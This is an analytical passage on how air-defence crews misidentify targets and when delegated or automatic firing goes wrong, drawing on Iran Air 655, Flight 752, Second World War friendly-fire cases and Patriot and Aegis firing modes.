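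## How targets are identified, late or wrongly

Standing orders depend on how a crew labels a contact, so even a careful order can lead to a wrong shot if the label is wrong. Crews base the label on several kinds of evidence, and an innocent aircraft can look suspicious on all of them.

### The evidence and its weak points

Aircraft were hard to tell apart in the Persian Gulf in 1988. Rear Admiral William Fogarty described the difficulties in his inquiry for the U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The US cruiser *Vincennes* had shot down the airliner, Iran Air 655, on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

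Crews most want a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The ship sends a radio challenge, and the aircraft's transponder replies in one of several modes. Modes I and II are military, while Mode III carries the code that air traffic controllers assign to any aircraft. Mode IV is encrypted, so a correct reply should come only from a friend. Fogarty considered it the only mode that could settle whether to shoot. An enemy pilot can send a Mode III code to pass as an airliner. US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use Modes I, II and III, sometimes while following civil air routes.

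A missing IFF reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. Its transponder may be broken, switched off or set to an old code, and sometimes the ship's own equipment is at fault, as it was on *Gettysburg*. An airliner has no Mode IV transponder, so it cannot send the one reply that would rule it out as hostile. Attackers do often stay silent, as the Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened US ships on 18 April 1988 did all day, but silence is strong evidence of hostility only if friendly and neutral aircraft nearly always reply.

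Radar gives a contact's position, speed and altitude but not its type. The operators on *Vincennes* could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Crews therefore look for behaviour that fits an airliner, such as keeping to an air corridor. In the Gulf, though, the corridors covered at least half of the navigable water, and Iraqi pilots flew along them on their way to attack ships. Altitude was more useful. Fogarty thought crews would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but an airliner that has just taken off is still below that height.

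Radar emissions can also identify an aircraft. A targeting radar identifies a fighter, but the pilot can leave it off. A weather radar suggests an airliner, but the ship's receivers may not detect it. *Vincennes* had only a marginal chance of detecting the radar on Iran Air 655, because its beam was narrow and the aircraft was climbing. The crew detected no radar from the aircraft, which was consistent with either an airliner or a fighter with its radar off.

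Flight plans help a crew identify an aircraft if the crew have them and the aircraft is on time. More than 1,000 airliners a week crossed the Gulf, and the US task force first sent its ships a list of flights on 28 June. Each ship had one radio that could receive civil frequencies, and it stayed on the distress frequency. Retuning it could take an hour, so a crew could not easily listen to a pilot talking to a control tower.

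Sharing tracks over a data link can spread an error or attach it to the wrong aircraft. *Vincennes*'s system first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then adopted 4131, the number the frigate *Sides* had reported it under. A few minutes later, the British destroyer *Manchester* transmitted a friendly aircraft's track, more than 100 miles away, under the number 4474. A console operator on *Vincennes* opened that track for five seconds, and its speed was 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been flying at about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over 4131 because no second aircraft had that number at the time. His finding does not cover the reuse of 4474, so the similar speeds may be a coincidence or a sign that someone read the wrong track.

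Seeing an aircraft is usually enough to identify it. But visibility on 3 July was only 8 to 10 miles, and the captain of *Vincennes* thought he had to fire before the contact came much closer than 10 miles. No American fighter was close enough to identify it by sight.

### When most hostile labels are wrong

Even accurate identification produces many false alarms when few contacts are hostile. Suppose that crews in some area track 1,000 friendly or neutral aircraft and 5 hostile ones, and that they correctly label 99% of the friends (counting neutrals as friends) and 95% of the attackers. They will call 10 friends hostile, which is 1% of 1,000, and 4.75 attackers hostile, which is 95% of 5. The chance that a contact labelled hostile really is hostile is then:

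4.75 / (4.75 + 10) ≈ 32%

Crews label 99% of friends correctly, but about two-thirds of the contacts they label hostile are friends. The 99% figure is therefore not the chance that any given label is right.

If the crew weigh only lives, 32% is enough to justify firing when the contact might otherwise be a helicopter carrying four people, since that threshold was about 10%. It is far below the 89% threshold for an airliner.

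A missing IFF reply can be even weaker evidence that a contact is hostile. If 5% of the 1,000 friends and all 5 attackers fail to reply, only 5 of the 55 silent contacts, or 9%, are hostile.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If the crews put the 14.75 "hostile" contacts through another test of the same accuracy, on average 4.5 attackers and 0.1 friends are still labelled hostile, so the label is now right 98% of the time. If the second observer just repeats the first, the label is still right only 32% of the time, although the crew will probably feel more certain.

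These results depend on the number of attackers, which nobody knows exactly. With 50 attackers instead of 5, the first label would be right 83% of the time. Crews can also learn the wrong odds from experience, because they mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. In the month before 3 July, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and 2 were airliners. But at Bandar Abbas, the Iranian airfield from which Iran Air 655 took off, six airliners were due to leave on 3 July, while F-14 fighters had been flying about one patrol a day.

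### Iran Air 655

*Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai, and the crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iranian fighters had taken off during a similar battle in April. Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Under the task force's instructions, crews also had to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner started with a label close to hostile.

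The US investigators reconstructed the seven minutes of the flight from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and testimony. Distances are in nautical miles:

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's systems recorded | What people reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft over the runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet, with Mode III code 6760 | Several of the crew hear, or think they hear, a report of F-14s |
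| 06:49 | About 40 miles, climbing | The crew send the first warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | An operator sees a Mode II reply and reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain's air-defence adviser tells the task force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers decides not to fire yet |
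| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,400 feet | *Sides* sends the last warning on the civil distress frequency |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 miles, above 12,300 feet | Rogers turns the firing key after hearing that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The F-14 label came mainly from a Mode II reading of 1100, a code the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator read it on a separate indicator that picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand to follow an aircraft. He apparently left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The ship's main computers never linked a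 Mode II reply to the airliner's track, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send one.

The same operator had checked the airline schedule when the track first appeared, but the crew still misidentified the aircraft. Iran Air 655 was 27 minutes late, which presumably made it harder to match to the schedule. In an interview published by ADST, an oral history association for American diplomats, one diplomat recalled speculation that the Navy had not expected an airliner there and had not been prudent enough.

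The pilot's failure to answer the warnings was also weak evidence of his intentions. US crews sent nine warnings, five of them on a military frequency that they had been told airliners would not answer. The pilot was busy with the climb and was talking to air traffic controllers, so Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency either. Even a pilot who heard a warning might not have known it was for him. On 8 June, a British Airways crew had answered a challenge that the frigate *Halyburton* was sending to an aircraft landing at Dubai. They turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

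The reported descent is the hardest error to explain. The ship's radar and the airliner's altitude signal both showed a steady climb, and operators could read the altitude at their consoles. Yet the tactical information coordinator told the officers over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. According to Fogarty, he may have swapped range and altitude. Alternatively, he may have called out only ranges, which were falling, and his listeners may have mistaken them for altitudes.

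Fogarty also consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts or rejects information that does not fit. Experiments on crews can test this explanation more directly than an inquiry can. Some of the crew's memories may also have formed after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after impact.

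The tapes let investigators recover the button presses at most consoles, but not at those of Rogers and his two senior advisers. The investigators could establish which information was available to Rogers, but not what he looked at.

### Did the errors cause the shot?

The officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer data alone. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither the F-14 label nor the reported descent was likely to have been decisive. He argued that without them, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. All three considered the decision to fire reasonable given what the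 crew had told Rogers.

Rogers's behaviour fits Crist's view somewhat better. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The reports of a descent came after that. But by then the aircraft was also nearing the 10-mile range, inside which his missiles became less effective.

If Crowe was right, Rogers would have fired on an airliner that left late, missed a radio call and flew its normal route, even if no one had misread an indicator. The instruction to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, which Crist decided to have corrected, would then deserve much of the blame.

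### How a wrong label survives

By the time Rogers turned the key, people he trusted had told him that the aircraft was an F-14. They were mostly repeating one momentary reading, along with a vague report of F-14s that the ship's signals intelligence team denied making. An operator had also typed "F-14" on to the track on the large screens, where the label appeared next to accurate radar data with no sign that a person had added it. A computer can also make the initial misidentification, as Patriot did in 2003.

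Rogers's adviser also reported an F-14 to the task force commander, who agreed to the engagement provided the crew warned the aircraft first. The commander had no working data link and could not check the report, so his agreement gave the identification more authority without adding any evidence for it.

Crew members on *Sides*, 18 miles away, had better evidence. They saw the aircraft climbing, and at least one judged it to be a scheduled passenger flight. Another person on board noticed growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft. But the ship's tactical action officer did not recall hearing that assessment, and Rogers did not list it among the things he knew when he fired.

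At about 06:51, an officer on *Vincennes* who had watched the aircraft slowly climb questioned the label, telling Rogers and his adviser "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark. He turned the firing key about three minutes later, so the crew had time to stop the shot if someone had followed up.

Nobody was clearly responsible for checking the aircraft's altitude. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him and made him the ship's main voice on the task force radio. A less experienced officer took over the desk that normally coordinated air defence, which according to Crist removed a double check. Crist pointed out that the adviser could have seen the climb on the readout in front of him. Instead, he accepted the reports that people were by then shouting.

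More than nine hours after the shootdown, the ship's crew was still wrongly reporting the aircraft as an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet, even though the task force already knew that an airliner was overdue at Dubai. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found the opposite, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

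### Reopening the question

Several of the proposed changes would have made a contradiction easier to notice. The large screens could not show altitude, so Fogarty asked the Navy to consider adding it. Crowe suggested showing whether a contact was ascending or descending. Fogarty also wanted the IFF indicator to follow the selected aircraft automatically, which would have prevented this Mode II error. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

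Better displays would probably not have been enough, because a display helps only if someone looks at it while still willing to change their mind. The coordinator who reported a descent had the correct altitude on his own console.

Crowe addressed this more directly by suggesting that an officer confirm or reject important reports, especially any that change the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire. On hearing "descending", the officer would read the altitude from his own console. That takes a few seconds, and the investigators concluded that about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

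A label could also show the evidence for it. The tags on the large screens had room for 24 characters, just enough for "F-14? MODE II ONCE 0650Z". A crew who read that would know the basis for the identification and could challenge the aircraft again. The coordinator did challenge it again after the Mode II report and got only a Mode III reply, but nobody who saw only the "F-14" tag had a reason to ask about the result.

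Crews can also ask other forces whether an aircraft is theirs, but this works only if the person who answers knows about the flight. In February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an unidentified drone over the Red Sea. The drone, an American MQ-9 Reaper, survived only because both missiles failed to hit it. Germany's defence ministry said the crew had first asked allies whether the drone was theirs, and nobody had claimed it. As with the Gazelle off East Falkland, the lack of an answer looked like evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

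### The cost of waiting

Each of these checks takes time, and crews sometimes lose an opportunity as a result. On the night of 30 November 1942, an American force under Rear Admiral Carleton Wright met Japanese destroyers off Guadalcanal. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Tassafaronga*, Wright's flagship detected them by radar at 23:06, 23,000 yards away. At 23:15 they were 7,000 yards from the leading American destroyer, *Fletcher*. Commander William Cole, aboard *Fletcher*, asked for permission to launch torpedoes.

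Two minutes later Wright said no, and the two men argued about whether the Japanese were in a suitable position. Wright then gave permission. The delay was shorter according to his own action report, in which, the Destroyer History Foundation notes, he recorded receiving the request at 23:17 and hearing that the destroyers had fired by 23:20. In both accounts, the wait was about five minutes at most.

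The Americans lost one heavy cruiser and had three damaged while sinking only one Japanese ship. Once the American cruisers opened fire, their gun flashes lit them up for the Japanese torpedo crews. The Destroyer History Foundation believes Cole was in an ideal position to attack before the delay.

The delay clearly lost the Americans an opportunity, but it is much less certain that it caused their defeat, since an earlier launch might also have failed. Rebellion Research's *Battle of Tassafaronga* accepts most of the criticism of Wright but notes that American torpedoes were notoriously unreliable at the time. Japanese lookouts had also spotted the Americans at 23:12, three minutes before Cole's request, so he had already lost some of the surprise.

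Wright and Cole disagreed about the enemy's position, but doubts about identity use up time in the same way. The organisation of the American force made the delay more likely. Wright had only just taken command, and according to the U.S. Navy he held one conference, issued his general doctrine and sailed. *The Battle of Tassafaronga*, a Navy combat narrative on ibiblio, records that the officers only "briefly discussed" the battle plan. *Fletcher* was the only ship in the force whose crew had used the new search radar in a surface battle. But according to the Destroyer History Foundation, the plan allowed only the admiral to give the order to open fire.

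## When the local crew decides to fire

Wright kept the decision to open fire for himself at Tassafaronga. Seven weeks earlier, Rear Admiral Norman Scott's battle plan had let his cruisers fire on any target without waiting for his order. On the night of 11 October 1942 they surprised a Japanese force off Cape Esperance, at the north-western end of Guadalcanal, and Scott then had trouble getting them to stop firing.

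### What delegation buys

Letting crews decide when to fire saves more time than a single radio call takes, because they no longer wait their turn for one commander. Suppose an air defence commander needs 10 seconds to review and answer each request to fire. If twelve batteries ask at once, the last one waits two minutes. Against the slow sea-skimming missile in the earlier example, which left 50 seconds for a decision, only the first five would get an answer in time. Crews that decide for themselves can all do so at the same time.

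Letting local crews decide to fire also keeps the batteries useful if their headquarters cannot command them. If every shot needed central approval, an enemy could stop all the batteries from firing by bombing or jamming the headquarters.

Delegating the decision to fire works much better when the local crew has the relevant information than when someone elsewhere has it. A gunner who can see an aircraft diving at him knows more about it than an officer looking at a symbol on a screen 50 miles away. But the gunner is unlikely to know that a transport squadron has changed its route or that an airliner is running late. The soldiers who could have identified the Gazelle off East Falkland were at its brigade headquarters, and *Cardiff*'s crew did not know they needed to ask them.

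### What the commander keeps

A commander who delegates the decision to fire usually keeps a veto. To use it, they have to learn that a crew is about to fire, know or suspect something that the crew does not, and get an order through before the shot. If each of these has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the veto works about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Crews can raise the first of those chances by announcing their intentions. The air-defence adviser on *Vincennes* did this about three minutes before the ship fired on Iran Air 655, but the task force commander could not check the report and so had no basis for objecting.

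An announcement need not slow the crew down, because they can carry on without waiting for a reply. If twelve crews announce at once, the commander again has a two-minute queue, but it delays the commander's objections rather than the crews' shots.

Crews fire many delegated shots without announcing them. The commander then learns of the first one when a crew fires it, and by then other crews may have seen it too.

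### How one shot sets off others

On the evening of 7 December 1941, after a morning attack that had killed about 2,400 Americans, the gunners at Pearl Harbor had good reason to expect more Japanese aircraft. Around nine o'clock, six Wildcat fighters from the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* came in to land at Ford Island, the naval airfield in the middle of the harbour. They had been looking for the Japanese fleet and were short of fuel.

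Commanders ashore had sent word to the ships and the army's batteries that friendly fighters were coming, and the pilots had their lights on, but someone fired anyway. Accounts differ on which gun fired first, but within moments guns all round the harbour had joined in. Three of the six pilots died. One survivor, Ensign James Daniels, switched off his lights, flew clear and landed once the shooting had died down.

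The warning had gone out to the gunners' units, but it is uncertain how many of the gunners had heard it. Some who had may have fired anyway.

On the night of 11 July 1943, two days into the Allied invasion of Sicily, 144 American transport aircraft set out from Tunisia with about 2,000 paratroopers to reinforce the troops near Gela. Lieutenant General George Patton, whose army held the beachhead, had told his divisions that morning to expect them and to warn their antiaircraft gunners in particular. In the afternoon Major General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the paratroopers, checked with six gun crews and found that one had not received the warning.

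German aircraft attacked the beachhead and the ships offshore repeatedly that day, and again shortly before the transports arrived. Patton had begun to worry about his gunners and tried that evening to call off the drop, but he could not get through by radio.

The first transports dropped their men without trouble. Then a single machine gun opened fire, and guns on the beaches and ships followed. Some gunners shot at the paratroopers as they came down, and others shot at transports already heading home. By the usual count, 23 of the 144 aircraft never returned and another 37 came back badly damaged. More than 300 paratroopers and aircrew were dead, wounded or missing.

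Ridgway's check found that about 83% of the crews had the warning. With only six crews that is a very rough estimate, but suppose it held for a force of 100 guns, which leaves 17 without the warning. Suppose also that a warned crew never fires first and that an unwarned one has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one gun fires is then:

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%

Commanders would have to warn 98 of the 100 crews to reduce the chance of any gun firing to about 10%. Warning most of the crews would work quite well if each acted alone, since fewer than one gun would fire on average (17 × 0.05 = 0.85). It works much less well when the first shot can lead the other crews to fire.

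Crews join in partly because they treat another crew's fire as evidence. A gunner who sees tracer going up may reasonably assume that somebody has identified an enemy. The next gunner sees two guns firing and feels surer, although the second fired only because the first did. By the time fifty guns are firing, their crews may have no more evidence than the one frightened person who fired first. The same problem arose on *Vincennes*, where the F-14 label sounded better supported each time somebody repeated it.

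The shooting can also change how the target behaves. A pilot under fire may dive, weave or switch off his lights, as Daniels did, and each of these makes him look more like an attacker. Shell fragments and stray rounds fall on other positions, whose crews may think the aircraft has attacked them.

A weapons-tight order should stop one crew's fire from setting off another's, because each crew must make its own identification before firing. But a self-defence exception can let this happen again if crews may treat nearby gunfire as a sign of an attack. A standing order could close this gap by stating that another unit's fire does not identify a target. The other crews would then join in later when the first gunner is right, but that delay seems acceptable where commanders have just told everyone to expect friendly aircraft.

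### Guns that did not stop at once

At Cape Esperance, Scott reversed the course of his column of four cruisers and five destroyers, which left the three leading destroyers out of position to one side of the cruisers. When the cruiser *Helena* then reported radar contacts, Scott suspected that they might be his own destroyers.

*Helena*'s captain asked for permission to fire, although the plan did not require it. He used a short signal, and Scott's reply, "Roger", could mean either "message received" or "go ahead and fire". Scott apparently meant the first, but *Helena* opened fire at about 23:46, and the other ships followed.

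About a minute later Scott ordered them to stop, because he feared they were hitting his own ships. Some guns kept firing. He asked the destroyers' commander whether he was all right, and had the destroyers show their recognition lights. At about 23:51 he let his ships resume firing.

The fear was justified, because two of the destroyers, *Farenholt* and *Duncan*, were between the cruisers and the Japanese, and American shells hit both of them. Japanese shells also hit *Duncan*, and she sank the next day. Nobody knows exactly how many of the American hits came after Scott's order, so it may have come too late to make much difference even if every gunner had obeyed instantly.

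Scott still had advantages that few air defence commanders have. He was on the scene, noticed the danger within a minute, and had a working voice radio to every ship. But an order to a ship has to pass from the radio operator to the captain and then to the gunnery officer, who has to reach crews in noisy, enclosed turrets with a shell already loaded. The crew of each ship also have to believe that the order applies to the target in front of them, which by then may be shooting back.

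The Japanese commander, Rear Admiral Aritomo Goto, made a similar mistake. He thought the ships firing on him were Japanese, and at first he did not shoot back. He was fatally wounded within minutes, and his force lost a cruiser and a destroyer. If the contacts had been Scott's own destroyers, Scott would have wanted his captains to hold fire as Goto did.

### Flight 752

On the morning of 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile crew fired without the required approval and shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737-800 that had just taken off from Tehran's international airport. All 176 people on board died. They included 55 Canadians and 30 permanent residents of Canada, according to Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, a statement from Canada's Transportation Safety Board.

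The launcher was a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles, and it belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guard (Binnie, 2020). A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US troops in Iraq, and its air defence crews were waiting for the Americans to hit back.

Iran's civil aviation authorities published a "factual" report in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. Most of the press detail about the crew's actions comes from the first. The crew had moved the launcher that morning and failed to reset its north direction afterwards, which left the radar off by 107 degrees. The investigators wrote that this mistake "initiated a hazard chain", according to the German broadcaster DW.

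An error of that kind rotates the whole radar picture around the launcher. Distance, height and speed remain correct, but the direction is wrong. The gap between an aircraft's true and displayed positions is about 1.6 times its distance from the launcher (2 × sin 53.5° ≈ 1.6), so an airliner 10 km away would appear 16 km from its true position. The crew would therefore have seen an aircraft approaching from an area where airliners leaving the airport had no reason to be, and nothing on the usual departure route.

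The crew could have caught the angular error by comparing their screen with any flight whose position they knew, because every track would have been off by the same angle. They also had correct readings of the airliner's speed and height, though they may not have looked at them. According to the EurAsian Times, they mistook the airliner for a cruise missile.

Press accounts differ on whether the operator sought authorisation to fire. The Ukrainian Week's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet blames misaligned air defence system* (2020) reports that the operators did not seek it, while the EurAsian Times quotes the investigators as writing that the operator launched "without a response from the command center". The quotation deserves more weight than the paraphrase, and it suggests that he called and heard nothing back. The difference affects the remedy, because a better radio would help only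 an operator who tries to ask.

In either case the operator broke Iranian procedure, which, as the investigators described it, did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the command centre and had received no order to do so. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, said a few days after the shootdown that the operator had ten seconds to decide and that his communications were disrupted.

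Even if that is right about the first missile, the operator had more time before launching the second. The July report put the two launches 30 seconds apart. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, the final report put the two explosions 12 seconds apart. Both figures can be right only if the second missile flew for 18 seconds less than the first, which is hard to believe of a short-range weapon. Thirty seconds would have been enough for another call to the command centre. That call would probably have made no difference to the passengers, because Iran's investigators thought the second missile likely did not affect the aircraft.

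According to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*, the investigators' July report described several moments when people could have prevented the shootdown, and the investigators wrote that each failure had been necessary for the result. On this account, either resetting north or waiting for an answer would have saved the aircraft.

Canada's government had its own team review the evidence and published the results in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*. The team agreed with Iran that the shootdown was probably not planned, or at least found no evidence that it was, but disagreed about how far up the blame should go. It wrote that Iran's final report "falls well short" of a credible explanation and leaves out actions by military and civilian authorities that probably contributed. The team also pointed to failures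 of command and control, and CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned* quotes its complaint that Iran "refuses to analyze the full range of deficiencies in the military sector".

The two accounts therefore differ more about responsibility than about the last minute:

| Question | Iran's investigators | Canada's review |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the crew fire? | They mistook the airliner for a hostile target | They mistook it, and failures of command and control made that possible |
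| Was it deliberate? | No, it was human error | No evidence of premeditation, but this does not absolve Iran |
| Who is responsible? | Mainly the people who misaligned the launcher and ignored procedure | Iran's civilian and military authorities, through their decisions, actions and omissions |

Both Iran and Canada have a stake in the explanation. Iran's leaders had an obvious reason to prefer one that blamed only a single launcher's crew. Canada had lost dozens of its citizens, and its team relied partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. But Iran kept Canadian and Ukrainian investigators from examining the site fully and, according to the Canadian team, bulldozed it. The 107-degree figure comes only from Iran. It would explain the mistake well, but independent investigators have had little chance to test it.

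Canada's wider criticism is persuasive even if every detail of Iran's account is true. Somebody senior decided to leave the airspace open while missile crews nearby were expecting an attack. Military officials had given civilian controllers instructions about airline departures just over two hours before the missiles hit, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), so they knew airliners were a concern. The Iranian investigators said a change in the alert level allowed scheduled flights to resume. A commander who keeps flights going in those conditions is relying on every launcher crew to have a correctly aligned radar and a working radio.

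Having a person decide whether to fire was not enough either. According to Iran, the Tor's operator made that decision himself, but he had a false picture of the sky. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that operators control a weapon meaningfully only if they understand the situation, how the weapon's targeting works and where it is weak, and can question its output. They wrote these conditions with automation in mind, but the conditions apply equally to a crew with delegated authority to fire.

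### Three F-15s over Kuwait

The most recent large case is still partly unexplained. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

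Many people took this to mean a missile battery on the ground. The next day, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three unnamed sources, that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) repeated this claim but could not confirm it.

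The physical evidence fits an attack by a fighter reasonably well. One F-15E fell with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, and everyone got out, which suggests small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. This is still an inference from videos and survivors. CENTCOM declined to comment on the F/A-18, and seven months later there seems to be no public finding. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026, updated 5 October) lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire but does not identify who fired.

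If the press reports are right, this failure differed from the one over Sicily in that one pilot would have made the same mistake three times, with no other crew copying him. There might have been a chance to save the second and third aircraft, depending on the time between the shots, which nobody has published. But somebody would first have had to work out that a Kuwaiti pilot was firing at Americans. The F-15E crews might not have known this, because a heat-seeking missile can arrive without setting off a radar warning. A hold-fire order could have stopped only the next launch, since these missiles steer themselves.

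The usual procedure should have prevented even the first shot. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence first checks the other aircraft's transponder for a friendly code and, if none comes back, flies closer to look. He said that even an F-15E with its transponder off would not be a legitimate target unless it showed hostile intent. It is unclear whether the American transponders were on. The Kuwaitis, like the gunners in Sicily, had just been under attack. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and more drones were coming in that morning.

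### When the crew cannot reach its commander

A crew that calls and hears nothing has to choose between two risks, and often one of them is to themselves. The threshold from the discussion of standing orders, p > F / (F + H), gives a sense of how much the answer should vary. Take a launcher with a crew of four, and suppose that an attack would kill either the crew alone or the crew and 200 people at the base they defend. Firing then has the lower expected loss of life only if the chance that the contact is hostile is above:

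| If the contact is not hostile, it is | Only the crew is in danger | The crew and 200 others are in danger |
|---|---|---|
| A fighter with 2 people on board | 33% | 1% |
| An airliner with 176 people on board | 98% | 46% |

A crew protecting only themselves next to a busy airport would have to be almost certain that a target was hostile before firing. They can rarely be that sure after losing contact with the people who know which flights are due, so they should not fire without that link, even at some risk to their own lives. Soldiers have accepted more danger than passengers have, and the crew can often protect themselves in other ways, such as taking cover or shutting down the radar that a missile may be homing on.

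The same rule would be a bad one at a base under heavy attack with no civilian flights nearby. An enemy could switch off its defences simply by jamming the radio, and the people it failed to protect would far outnumber the crew of any friendly fighter that it spared. The US Army's rule, under which the last weapons control status stays in force, makes more sense there. Its weakness is that the status gets older by the minute while the crew cannot hear about changes. Commanders could deal with this by giving it an expiry time, so that weapons free drops to weapons tight after, say, half an hour without contact. (A machine that loses its link poses a similar choice, except that it may have no crew of its own to protect.)

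The harder objection is that crews will not obey a rule that might get them killed. Iran's procedure already forbade the shot, and the operator fired anyway. Commanders cannot count on the wording of an order to determine what an operator does in the ten seconds when he believes a cruise missile is coming at him. Training and a second radio would help.

If crews near an airport are on edge and their communications are unreliable, commanders can also ground the airliners until one of those conditions changes. They can do this hours earlier, and it requires no courage from anyone at a launcher.

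## Automatic firing modes and what they leave to the operator

According to Iran, the missile operator near Tehran chose to fire. A weapon in automatic mode fires at any contact that meets criteria people set beforehand, without an operator choosing to fire.

Descriptions of the Tor's criteria for firing automatically differ, so it is unclear whether automatic mode would have spared Flight 752. Bode and Watts infer that the launcher was in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently to match the system's stored profile of a cruise missile. But they also quote a report that automatic mode targets everything that does not identify itself as friendly. If that is right, a launcher in automatic mode would have fired on the airliner without waiting for the operator.

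### From criteria to a shot

An automatic mode follows a firing rule that someone sets in advance. The rule typically specifies a range of speeds, a band of altitudes, a heading towards the defended ship or base, and the zone in which it applies. The lack of a friendly IFF reply is often another condition. The computer checks each track against these conditions as the radar updates it. If a track meets them all, the computer classifies it as a threat, assigns a weapon and fires unless someone intervenes.

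Criteria that seem strict can be loose in the wrong place. Suppose that 1 in 10 friendly flights is as fast as a missile, 1 in 10 is heading for the battery, 1 in 20 is descending steeply and 1 in 50 fails to answer an IFF challenge. If these facts are unrelated, all four coincide in only 1 flight in 100,000. Now put the battery next to an airbase. Aircraft coming home will nearly all head towards the battery and descend, so only speed and IFF still set them apart from a missile, and 1 returning flight in 500 meets all the criteria. (The numbers are invented, but the RAF Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was descending to its base.)

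In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley calls this kind of logic "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley works for the US Army Research Laboratory and first studied Patriot in the late 1970s. He thinks operators have to handle ambiguous cases, provided they have the time and expertise.

### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer handles much of the engagement process, but the system does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

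Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s meant to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone had given Safeguard the go-ahead, its computer controlled the battle. That was reasonable in a nuclear war, when almost nothing friendly would be flying that high, but Patriot covers lower airspace that is full of aircraft. Patriot's automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, and operators could influence its logic at only a few points. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

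Aegis gives a ship's crew finer control. They can write rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that select tracks by features such as speed, altitude, bearing, range and identity, and set how the system responds. One rule might only alert the crew, while another lets the system fire by itself. A captain can therefore automate the defence against fast, low contacts from one direction and require human approval before the system fires on anything else.

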